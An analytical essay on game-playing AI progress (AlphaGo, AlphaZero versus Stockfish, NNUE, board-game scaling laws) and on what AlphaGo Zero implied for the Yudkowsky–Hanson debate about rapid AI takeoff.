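Other Go programs were already improving, too. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two researchers, had used neural networks to gain two or three ranks in a few months and reach 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. DeepMind left these newest programs out of its comparison. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but that it was unclear whether AlphaGo was still ahead when the trend was properly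 adjusted for effort.

Brundage's argument works well for AlphaGo Fan but much less well for later programs. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 GPUs in DeepMind's rating tournament, while AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs and was rated about 2,000 points higher. According to DeepMind (2018), a first-generation TPU runs a network roughly as fast as one high-end GPU, though the designs aren't directly comparable. Hardware during play therefore can't explain the later gain. AlphaGo Zero also used no human data, so the adjustment for that no longer applies. Brundage's case then rests on the large expert team and the compute that DeepMind spent on training.

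### Forecasts on record

After the Fan Hui match, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected to wait another decade or more. Some experts had said so, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, in *Wired*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

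Other forecasters were much closer. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Game AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Nobody had surveyed the field systematically, so the claim that experts were surprised rests on a few prominent examples.

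Yamashita's successful forecast is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks a forecast updated in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Bostrom extrapolated at a similar rate and got a date about nine years later than Yamashita's. They probably disagreed about how many ranks separated the best programs from the champion, which is hard to judge because professional ranks are so close together in strength.

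Christiano put AlphaGo Fan 4 or 5 stones above the programs of 2012, and the best humans one or two stones above AlphaGo Fan. At a stone a year, programs would have matched the best humans between 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates top human-level play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed human beginners. By these estimates, programs reached the top human level on time or up to three years early.

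Forecasts made just before the Lee match are less informative about the method, because the Fan Hui result was public by then. On March 8, 2016, the day before the first game, the overall forecast of AlphaGo's chance of winning was 65 percent on Good Judgment Open and 64 percent on Metaculus, both forecasting sites. Yudkowsky has recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said about 20 percent. That may be true of some of them, but it wasn't the overall forecast on either site.

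All these predictions are about when a program would overtake the best humans. Christiano's figure of ten years is about how far the programs had improved by October 2017, when they were already well beyond the best humans. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 Elo points above the version that beat Lee. The larger departure from the trend came in the year and a half after the Lee match, when no human was strong enough to compare the programs with, although the public remembers the match itself as the shock.

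### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Past progress was much better recorded in chess than in Go, and AlphaZero departed only slightly from the chess trend. The Swedish ratings that AI Impacts examined show no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes AlphaZero's appearance. But the ratings don't include AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released the program for others to test, so its strength has to be estimated from its matches with Stockfish.

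DeepMind announced the first match in December 2017. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. With draws counting half, it scored 64 percent, and the Elo formula converts that to 100 points:

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100.

DeepMind's AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish 8 by about 100 Elo points, which is two years of progress at chess's usual rate of 50 points a year. Stockfish 8 was released in 2016, about a year before AlphaZero, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend.

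Even that figure was in doubt. Ken Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) lists the main complaints about how DeepMind had set up Stockfish. Stockfish had one minute for every move, while tournament programs normally save time on easy moves for hard ones. Its 64 processor threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluated positions, which reportedly made its deeper searches less accurate. It also played without its usual library of openings and its tables of perfect endgame play. DeepMind had released only ten of the 100 games, all of them AlphaZero wins.

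Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, was struck that Stockfish had still drawn nearly three-quarters of its games against AlphaZero. He considered the results in Go and shogi greater achievements. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, and AlphaZero had a similar lead over humans in shogi but a lead of less than 700 in chess.

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish that addressed most of the complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

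AlphaZero also won matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. These results leave little doubt that AlphaZero was the stronger program.

But the margin was smaller than in 2017. AlphaZero scored 57.45 percent in the main match, a lead of about 52 Elo points. That is one year of ordinary progress, and its opponent was already about two years old, so by this measure AlphaZero was on the old trend or slightly behind it.

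Elo probably understates the difference, because frequent draws compress chess ratings. AlphaZero won 96 percent of the games that had a winner.

Hardware also complicates the comparison. Stockfish can't use GPUs or TPUs and AlphaZero needs them, so no test puts the two on equal machines. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Supporters of AlphaZero can cite this as a sign of much better judgement, but critics can answer that it did far more calculation on each position, using chips built for the purpose. The match shows which complete system was better, but not how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from the hardware.

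### How the engines absorbed the idea

Volunteers soon rebuilt AlphaZero's method in an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. In early 2019, Leela lost the 100-game TCEC final to Stockfish, with 9 wins to Stockfish's 10. It then won two of the next three titles, in Seasons 15 and 17.

Stockfish's developers responded by adopting part of the idea in August 2020, a change described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and uses the network only to score positions. Since a chess move changes little on the board, the program recalculates only part of the network after each move, which makes it fast enough for ordinary processors.

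The first NNUE networks were trained on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth, so they learned to estimate what a search would find without running one. AlphaZero's network also learns from its own searches, but NNUE's training is supervised, with no reward and no need to start from random play. Programmers first developed the technique for alpha-beta shogi programs.

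Stockfish's developers tested the new NNUE evaluation against the old one on the same hardware. In 60,000 fast games, it won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games with eight processor threads, it gained 89 points. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that it made these gains while searching about half as many positions per second. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* a total gain of about 130 points from version 11 to version 12, the first official release with NNUE.

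Self-play then began to influence Stockfish through its training data. For version 14, in 2021, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Version 18's training process, released in 2026, could use more than 100 billion positions from Leela's data. For Stockfish 19, the latest release, the developers had a strong Leela network re-evaluate all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, now learns to evaluate positions largely from a program trained by reinforcement learning.

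When Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation from the code in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the neural one, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in the Lichess forum post *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. At 50 points a year, 250 points is five years of progress, so the learned evaluation eventually improved chess programs more than AlphaZero's match results had suggested. This took three years and many rounds of improvement.

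These gains didn't put a program based on AlphaZero's design on top for long. Stockfish has won every TCEC season since 2020, including a 57.5 to 42.5 victory over Leela in 2025. In the Season 29 final in 2026, it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela missed that final because it finished third in the top division, with 31 points to Stockfish's 35 and Reckless's 34 (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*).

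### Whether chess sped up

Stockfish's ratings over the past decade look more like a modest one-time jump than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. The Stockfish team estimated that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top program of 2016. That is about 80 points a year over five years, compared with a long-run rate of 50. The extra 30 points a year add up to 150 points, or three years of progress at the old rate. Stockfish switched to a neural evaluation during this period.

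Progress has since slowed. In spring 2025, Chessdom's *New record* reported a rating of 3,707 for Stockfish on the TCEC list. Version 13, from February 2021, was rated 3,522 on the same list. The gain of 185 points in about four years is about 46 points a year, close to the historical average. Each of the last three major releases, starting with Stockfish 17, gained a maximum of 44 to 46 points in the developers' own tests.

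The old and new rates are hard to compare directly because Grace attributed about half of the old 50 points a year to faster machines, while Stockfish's developers compare versions of the program on the same machines. Software alone may therefore be improving faster than it did before 2013. If so, neural networks are one possible reason. Another is that more effort now goes into chess programs, since volunteers donate large amounts of computing time to test changes to Stockfish, and the project can draw freely on Leela's data.

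Progress has slowed but not stopped, though some people had expected it to stop. Regan estimated in 2017 that perfect chess would have a rating of no more than 3,500 or 3,600. He reasoned that a slightly randomized version of a champion program could score 10 to 15 percent against even a perfect opponent by drawing some games. That score corresponds to a rating gap of about 300 to 380 points, and the best programs at the time had TCEC ratings a little above 3,200.

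Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) combined Regan's ceiling with the usual gain of 50 points a year. It put AlphaZero at around 3,500 and concluded that ratings could keep rising for only a couple of years. A gain of 185 points on a single list between 2021 and 2025 shows that programs had more room to improve than this forecast allowed. Stockfish's rating of 3,707 doesn't disprove the ceiling by itself, because scales can differ between lists and between years on the same list.

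### Why Go moved so much more

One explanation for the contrast is that programmers had worked on chess intensively for decades, while Go had attracted so little investment that, in Christiano's view, fast progress became possible as soon as a well-funded team tried. Another is that chess programs had less room for rating gains, because the best ones already made few errors and because draws compress the ratings. A third is that chess programs already had a good handwritten evaluation function, which AlphaZero's network improved on. Go programmers had never managed to write one, so a learned evaluation function helped Go programs much more.

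AlphaZero also played shogi using the same method, which gives a partial check on these explanations. It won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, a lead of about 400 Elo points, compared with 52 in chess. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, and they relied on alpha-beta search and tuned evaluation functions much like those in chess. The result therefore counts against the idea that AlphaZero gained little wherever programmers already had a workable evaluation function. It fits the other two explanations about equally well, since programmers had worked less on shogi than on chess, and shogi has far fewer draws.

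Comparing Go with chess can't show which explanation is right, because the games differ all at once in how much effort programmers had put into them, how much room was left for improvement and how good earlier programs were. A fair test of the effort explanation would need a game that programmers had neglected as much as Go but in which strong players usually draw, or a heavily studied game with few draws. The two results also aren't independent evidence about reinforcement learning, because one laboratory produced both with closely related programs, and people study them because they succeeded.

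The two games also don't show whether self-play changes the long-run rate of progress. Chess records are detailed enough to measure that rate, and it has returned to roughly the old figure. The departure was much larger in Go, but nobody has kept ratings as detailed as those for chess, and DeepMind's published series covers only two years. The AlphaGo period was a jump in level if Go programs have since improved by a stone a year, and the start of a different rate if they have improved much faster or hardly at all. The ratings from 2015 to 2017 would look the same in every case.

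## How playing strength grows with compute

A chart of ratings by date mixes two causes of progress, better methods and more compute. To separate them, researchers have to train with the same method many times, using different amounts of compute. Hundreds of full-sized AlphaZero runs would cost too much for most researchers, so those who have tried this used smaller games. In these games, the Elo rating of the best program at each level of compute rises by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers call this kind of measured relationship a scaling law.

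### Two hundred Hex programs

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Hex players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones rated the models by having them play each other. Hex can't end in a draw, so draws don't compress the ratings as they do in chess.

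Each training run followed a rough S-curve, with the program playing near-randomly at first, then improving quickly, then levelling off. Jones also took the best result any run reached at each compute budget. This frontier was much straighter, rising by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute until it approached perfect play.

The same experiments can therefore look abrupt or smooth. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that small increases in AlphaGo Zero's training time sometimes produced large improvements, followed by plateaus. In Hex, playing strength normally rises quickly and then plateaus within a single run, even though the best result for each compute budget improves steadily.

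Doubling the compute is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds 500 × 0.301, or about 150 points. The Elo formula turns this into a chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.42 ≈ 0.70.

Jones rounds this to a rule that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about 2/3 of the time. He suggests a simple model to explain it, in which each unit of compute gives a player one random attempt at a good strategy, and the player with the best attempt wins. If one player makes two attempts and the other makes one, each of the three attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with probability 2/3.

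*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The best of *n* independent attempts beats the best of *m* with probability n/(n + m), which corresponds to a difference of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. Repeated guessing therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Jones's programs gained somewhat more, as we'd expect if they learn from earlier attempts, but the model is too crude for us to conclude much from the difference.

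### From small boards to large ones

The frontiers for different boards had similar slopes, but larger boards needed more compute. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones fitted a single formula to compute and board size, and used results from small boards to predict the frontier on larger ones. The predictions became more accurate as he included more board sizes.

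Researchers can study a problem that takes a lot of compute by working on smaller versions of it, provided they are similar enough to the original. Chess has no obvious series of smaller boards, as Hex does. Bertil Braun, who built a chess program on a small budget in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), considered tuning it on 7×7 and 9×9 Go. He found that these games were short and strongly favoured the first player, and decided that the settings probably wouldn't carry over to chess.

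### More training or more search

An AlphaZero program uses compute during training and again when it searches for a move. Jones found that one can partly replace the other. Each tenfold increase in training compute meant that a Hex program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position.

This exchange suits a developer who trains a program once and runs it many times. Suppose training takes 1 million units of compute and each game takes 15. Ten times as much training takes an extra 9 million units and cuts the compute per game to 1 unit. This saves 14 units per game, which offsets the extra training after about 640,000 games. For a single championship match, searching longer would take much less compute than training more.

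Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, replicated and extended Jones's work for the research group Epoch AI. For weak Hex programs, they could cut training compute tenfold by using about 40 times as much compute for search. For strong ones, using about 40 times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed by only a factor of 13. This trade-off disappeared at perfect play, which requires a minimum amount of both. Larger networks alone stopped improving play about 500 points below perfect, and only more search could close that gap.

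Search also has diminishing returns in chess. Braun tested his finished program against versions of Stockfish 13 limited to searching a fixed number of positions per move.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Some of the decline may come from the test itself. The two deepest settings examined several lines at once, which can make the search less accurate. Strong chess programs also draw more often. Even so, AlphaZero-style programs have gained more from extra thinking time than conventional ones, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

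### Elo as a logarithm

A straight line in Elo can make growth in playing strength look slower than it is, because Elo is logarithmic. In the Elo model, each player has a strength γ, and player A's expected score against player B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), as if each player held γ lottery tickets and a single draw decided the winner. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ), so a gain of 400 points means ten times the strength.

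If a program gains *c* Elo points per tenfold increase in compute C, then

γ is proportional to C^(c/400).

This relationship is a power law. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in compute give an exponent of 1.25, so doubling the compute multiplies strength by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The player with twice the compute therefore has odds of about 2.4 to 1, which is again about a 70 percent chance of winning.

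In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used this relationship to study Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 220 Elo points, and a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins only about 59 percent of games.

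The two games differ a lot in length and in the number of moves available, so the matching exponents suggest that the law may hold across a family of games. But strength grew much faster with compute in Hex, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. It could be because of the game, or because Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

Neumann and Gros also measured how strength depends on network size when training compute isn't a constraint. In Connect Four, strength grew as size to the power 0.88. Combined with the exponent for compute, 0.55, this means the best network size for a budget grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a network about four times as large and stop training well before its strength levels off.

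By this formula, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute it used to train them. If that's right, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute. But Go, chess and shogi are much larger games than the two in the study, and DeepMind used a different type of network. Small networks also evaluate positions faster during play, an advantage the formula doesn't include.

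### Why the law might hold, and where it breaks

One possible explanation starts with how often positions occur. A Connect Four game begins with an empty board and seven possible moves. If players move at random, each position after the first move occurs in a seventh of games, and each sequence of two moves in a forty-ninth. If different sequences lead to different positions, each move also multiplies the number of possible positions by seven. The frequency of a position is therefore roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

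Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found this pattern in the games of trained AlphaZero programs, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1. They connect it to a theory from language-model research in which networks learn the most common tasks first and larger networks learn more tasks. Each additional task is rarer, so learning it reduces the average error by less, and the error falls as a power law as networks grow.

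Some of their measurements fit this theory. Connect Four networks evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and are harder to solve. When the researchers changed how randomly the programs chose moves, the distribution of positions and the scaling exponent changed together. But accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp drop. Neumann and Gros also do not have a complete explanation of how position frequencies lead to Elo ratings.

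The law also failed in checkers and Oware (an African board game about capturing seeds). Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the decline wasn't because the programs had reached perfect play.

In Oware and checkers, pieces leave the board until few remain, and many games therefore end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks became very good at these simple endings but got worse at openings, which matter more. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forget openings because the estimated values of openings keep changing during training, while the values of endings stay fixed. The evidence for this is weaker in checkers than in Oware.

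A related reversal occurred without self-play in Craftax, a computer game of survival and exploration. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play it. The larger of two networks did better at one compute budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. At the middle budget, the agents had learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies outside it. The researchers think this favoured the smaller network because it could reuse its capacity for the new skill and trained on more gameplay for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every reinforcement learning problem.

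### How the metric changes the picture

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the results of larger training runs from smaller ones in two games, Craftax and a space shooter called Starpilot. To get an Elo rating for a single-player game, they compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels and counted the higher score as a win. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of small runs and used it to predict the rating of a run with 100 times the compute of the largest of them. The prediction was about 80 points too high in both games, an error slightly larger than the effect of doubling the compute.

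The agents' average game scores were much harder to extrapolate, especially in Craftax, because game designers don't award points in proportion to what an agent has learned. An agent's score may therefore jump because of the scoring system, even while its Elo rating rises steadily.

Whether one developer's lead appears to last can also depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. On any metric with an upper limit, such as the percentage of games won against a fixed opponent, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. The researchers call metrics on which the gap closes "meek" and those on which it never closes "mighty". A metric without an upper limit is normally mighty unless it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

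In this invented example, two developers' programs start with a rating of 2,000, equal to that of a fixed opponent, and gain 500 points each time their compute grows tenfold. One developer's compute grows tenfold every four years, while the other's grows a hundredfold in the same time.

| Year | Slower developer | Faster developer | Gap in Elo | Wins against the fixed opponent | Gap in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
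| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 250 | 80.8% and 94.7% | 13.8 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 500 | 94.7% and 99.7% | 5.0 points |
| 8 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 99.7% and 99.999% | 0.3 points |

By year 8, the slower developer has almost caught up in games against the fixed opponent, but would lose nearly every game against the faster one. Which metric matters depends on what people want the program for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A stronger engine is therefore no use to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it still helps someone entering an engine tournament. In games such as Connect Four, where programs can reach perfect play, even an Elo lead eventually disappears.

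Win rates can also make steady progress look like a jump. A program that improves at a steady 200 Elo points a year wins about 9 percent of its games against a human champion two years before the two are equally strong, and about 91 percent two years after. News reports about the first victory over a champion appear when the program reaches a particular human level, which may fall anywhere on a smooth curve.

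### A project with a thousand times the compute

An illustrative calculation shows how much a large budget alone could do. Suppose a project spends 1,000 times as much training compute as its rivals, and strength rises by 500 Elo points per tenfold, as in Hex. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases, so

3 × 500 = 1,500 Elo points

1,500 / 200 = 7.5 years of progress,

if the old trend is 200 points a year, the rate Christiano used for Go. The new program is still on the scaling curve.

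The result depends heavily on the slope, which differs between games.

| Assumed slope | Elo per tenfold compute | Chance of winning with double the compute | Gain from 1,000 times the compute | Years at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Independent attempts | 400 | 67% | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 660 | 3.3 |

Even the largest of these gains is smaller than the ten-year jump that AI Impacts calls substantial. If the project took a year, it would be 6.5 years ahead of the trend at the Hex slope. Getting ten years ahead in one year would take a gain of 2,200 points, which would require about 25,000 times the compute.

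Such a leap is also hard to repeat, because the project would need a million times its rivals' original compute to gain another 1,500 points. If it can't keep increasing its spending, it gets a one-time jump in strength, and its rate of progress afterwards depends on how fast compute grows.

These studies support forecasts for an existing method when the developer chooses a suitable network and settings for each compute budget. Training one program for longer isn't enough. Late in Braun's chess project, another nine hours of training raised the average rating by only about 3 points. A larger network caught up with the smaller one but didn't clearly surpass it. Braun concluded that a large improvement would probably need a different training setup, such as deeper searches during self-play or more new games.

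A better method can shift the whole curve. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher says that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, needed 40 times less compute to train to a very high level. At the Hex slope, a 40-fold reduction corresponds to about 800 Elo points, or four years of the old Go trend. Jang estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. Nobody could have predicted the size or date of the 40-fold reduction from AlphaZero's scaling curve.

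The same problem applies to AlphaGo Zero, which was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012. At the Hex slope, compute alone would explain that lead only if DeepMind had used 2.5 million times as much compute as those programs did. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the older programs relied mostly on search during play and had no comparable training curve. Before 2017, forecasters had no scaling law to extrapolate for AlphaGo Zero's method. Anthony, Tian and Barber published expert iteration, a similar method that they tested in Hex, only a few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, so experiments on small boards could have given outsiders very little warning.

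## What AlphaGo Zero was said to show about general AI

AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, but people soon argued about what it implied for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the mental work people do. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether one AI system might improve quickly enough to outstrip the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this could happen within weeks or hours, while Hanson expected many systems and their owners to improve together. AlphaGo Zero reopened that debate, and in 2021 Christiano added an argument about where jumps in progress tend to happen.

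| Person | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A simple program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. One laboratory pulled far ahead. The gain was fast without any self-improvement. | Accumulated knowledge is a weak brake on rapid gains. |
| Hanson | Foom means one system beating the whole world at a very broad range of tasks. AlphaGo Zero is one more simple general tool. Broad ability needs complex combinations of many tools. | AlphaGo Zero says very little about foom. |
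| Christiano | Large jumps happen mostly where few people have worked. Valuable fields attract many people. | Progress toward AI that transforms the economy will be mostly steady. |

### Yudkowsky's case

According to Yudkowsky's article for MIRI, Hanson thought during the 2008 debate that a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered less than knowledge of each field and specialized parts from many companies. On that view, no AI could improve quickly in many fields at once, because it would first have to acquire all that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did not use the standard openings and tactics that players had developed over centuries, and it was stronger without them.

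But Go is unusual in how easily a program can replace human knowledge with practice. No set of rules lets a computer predict how a patient will respond to a new drug, so somebody has to run the trial. The only human knowledge AlphaGo Zero did without was also knowledge about Go, and it still relied on decades of machine learning research, including tree search and a network design from image recognition.

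Yudkowsky expected this objection. He suggested that his opponents would now have to assume that many facts about the world are hard to discover, and that AI systems can't quickly absorb the facts people have already collected. He asked them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

He also argued that a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to pull so far ahead if progress depended on parts from many companies. He reasoned that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the explanation must be either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders soon copied the method, so the lead was short. A temporary lead matters for foom only if the leader can use it to get further ahead, and AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go didn't help it design better Go programs.

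The speed of learning also impressed Yudkowsky, since AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional, who plays about five games a day, would need 11,500 years to play the 21 million games in AlphaZero's Go training. At the same pace, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take about 2,700 years. The program needed far more practice than a person does, and was fast because a computer can play Go much faster than people can.

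A thousand professionals could also play 4.9 million games in less than three years, but none of them could learn directly from every game, as a single network can. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI system could overtake a whole community of experts, at least where practice takes few resources. But the three days cover only one training run, which followed years of work by human researchers, so that figure doesn't measure how fast AI research can go.

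Yudkowsky had better support for his claim that fast progress doesn't require a system that improves its own design. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, and people made all the design changes. He said he would have lost money betting against such a rapid gain. But extending his argument to general AI requires the premise that general ability also comes from a simple method with plenty of feedback, which a Go program can't establish.

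Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes another reason he later gave to expect jumps, which is that an AI system with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have far less than 95 percent of the ability of a system with all 20. AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. The page also raises the question of how strong DeepMind's second-best design was. If the laboratory's unpublished versions improved gradually, then part of the apparent jump arose because outsiders saw only a few of them.

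### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the relevant comparison is between one system and the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. One company can make a sudden advance in one product, but a nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many companies. He thought a Go program was like a product, while AGI would have a range of abilities more like a nation's.

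Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting methods for ordering long lists and linear regression for making predictions from data in almost any field. These tools hadn't produced anything close to AGI, because most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools but doubted that it was close to being the last one needed.

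This is a good answer to anyone who treats AlphaGo Zero as proof. Whether it was weak evidence depends partly on how often such advances happen. Hanson compared it to a large terrorist attack. Such an attack suggests that attacks are becoming more common, but each day without one suggests that they are becoming less common. If one theory predicts a jump like AlphaGo Zero in 20 percent of years and another predicts one in 10 percent, a year with a jump doubles the odds in favour of the first theory. Each year without a jump multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so six such years multiply them by about 0.49. One jump in seven years therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged.

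The comparison with a nation is less convincing. An economy grows steadily because its many parts improve at different times. In the earlier example, a chess program's 25 independent improvements gave the year's total a standard deviation of 10 Elo points. If all 25 rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 50. A method that improves many kinds of work at once could therefore make progress uneven even across a whole economy. AlphaGo Zero wasn't such a method, but it replaced a complicated set of handmade parts with something simpler. One reader objected that Hanson was ignoring this by counting it as just one more tool.

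Other readers described evidence that would change their minds. One who leaned toward Hanson said a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform would favour Yudkowsky, as would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Another wanted to know whether people are good at valuable tasks mainly because they learn well from trial and error or because they draw on a shared culture. The same reader asked whether slow human thinking is what holds research back, taking up perhaps 90 percent of the time. A third would have doubted foom more if networks that rewrote their own weights and design had not brought large gains.

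The record of capability and complexity would be the most useful of these, but the readers didn't agree on how to measure complexity. Counting the size of the program favours Yudkowsky's view, because a short program can train a very capable network. But this measure leaves out what the network learns from its data. That omission matters much more for a network trained on human writing than for AlphaGo Zero, whose program makes its own data from the rules of Go.

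### What language models add

Language models are the first AI systems with anything like the breadth Hanson had in mind. GPT-3 was mostly one large Transformer, a simple design for a system that does so many things. But developers train such models on a large share of everything people have written. So Yudkowsky was closer to right about the design, and Hanson about the need for human knowledge.

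The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's earlier predictions with AI up to GPT-4 and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, while Hanson credited AI's successes mostly to cheaper hardware. The compute used in large training runs then doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a hand-entered database of facts about the world. Hanson thought it was a promising route to AI, but it turned out to be a dead end.

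Some readers disputed this scoring, with good reason. Hanson had also called it fantasy to expect that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Language models come much closer to that than he expected, and his estimate that AGI might take centuries at past rates now looks far too long. Yudkowsky's record is hard to judge. He later said he had predicted that simple designs would generalize widely, but the essay finds no clear statement of that prediction in the original debate.

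Language models are also evidence about the assumption that Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write down. They need human knowledge, so AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to how developers would build general systems. But they learn an enormous amount of it in a single training run, so the need for knowledge that people have already written down slows AI systems much less than Hanson's view suggested. They could still be slowed by the need for knowledge that nobody has recorded or that someone must discover by experiment.

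No laboratory has pulled ahead in language models as DeepMind did in Go. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. This fits Hanson's expectation that many organizations would advance together.

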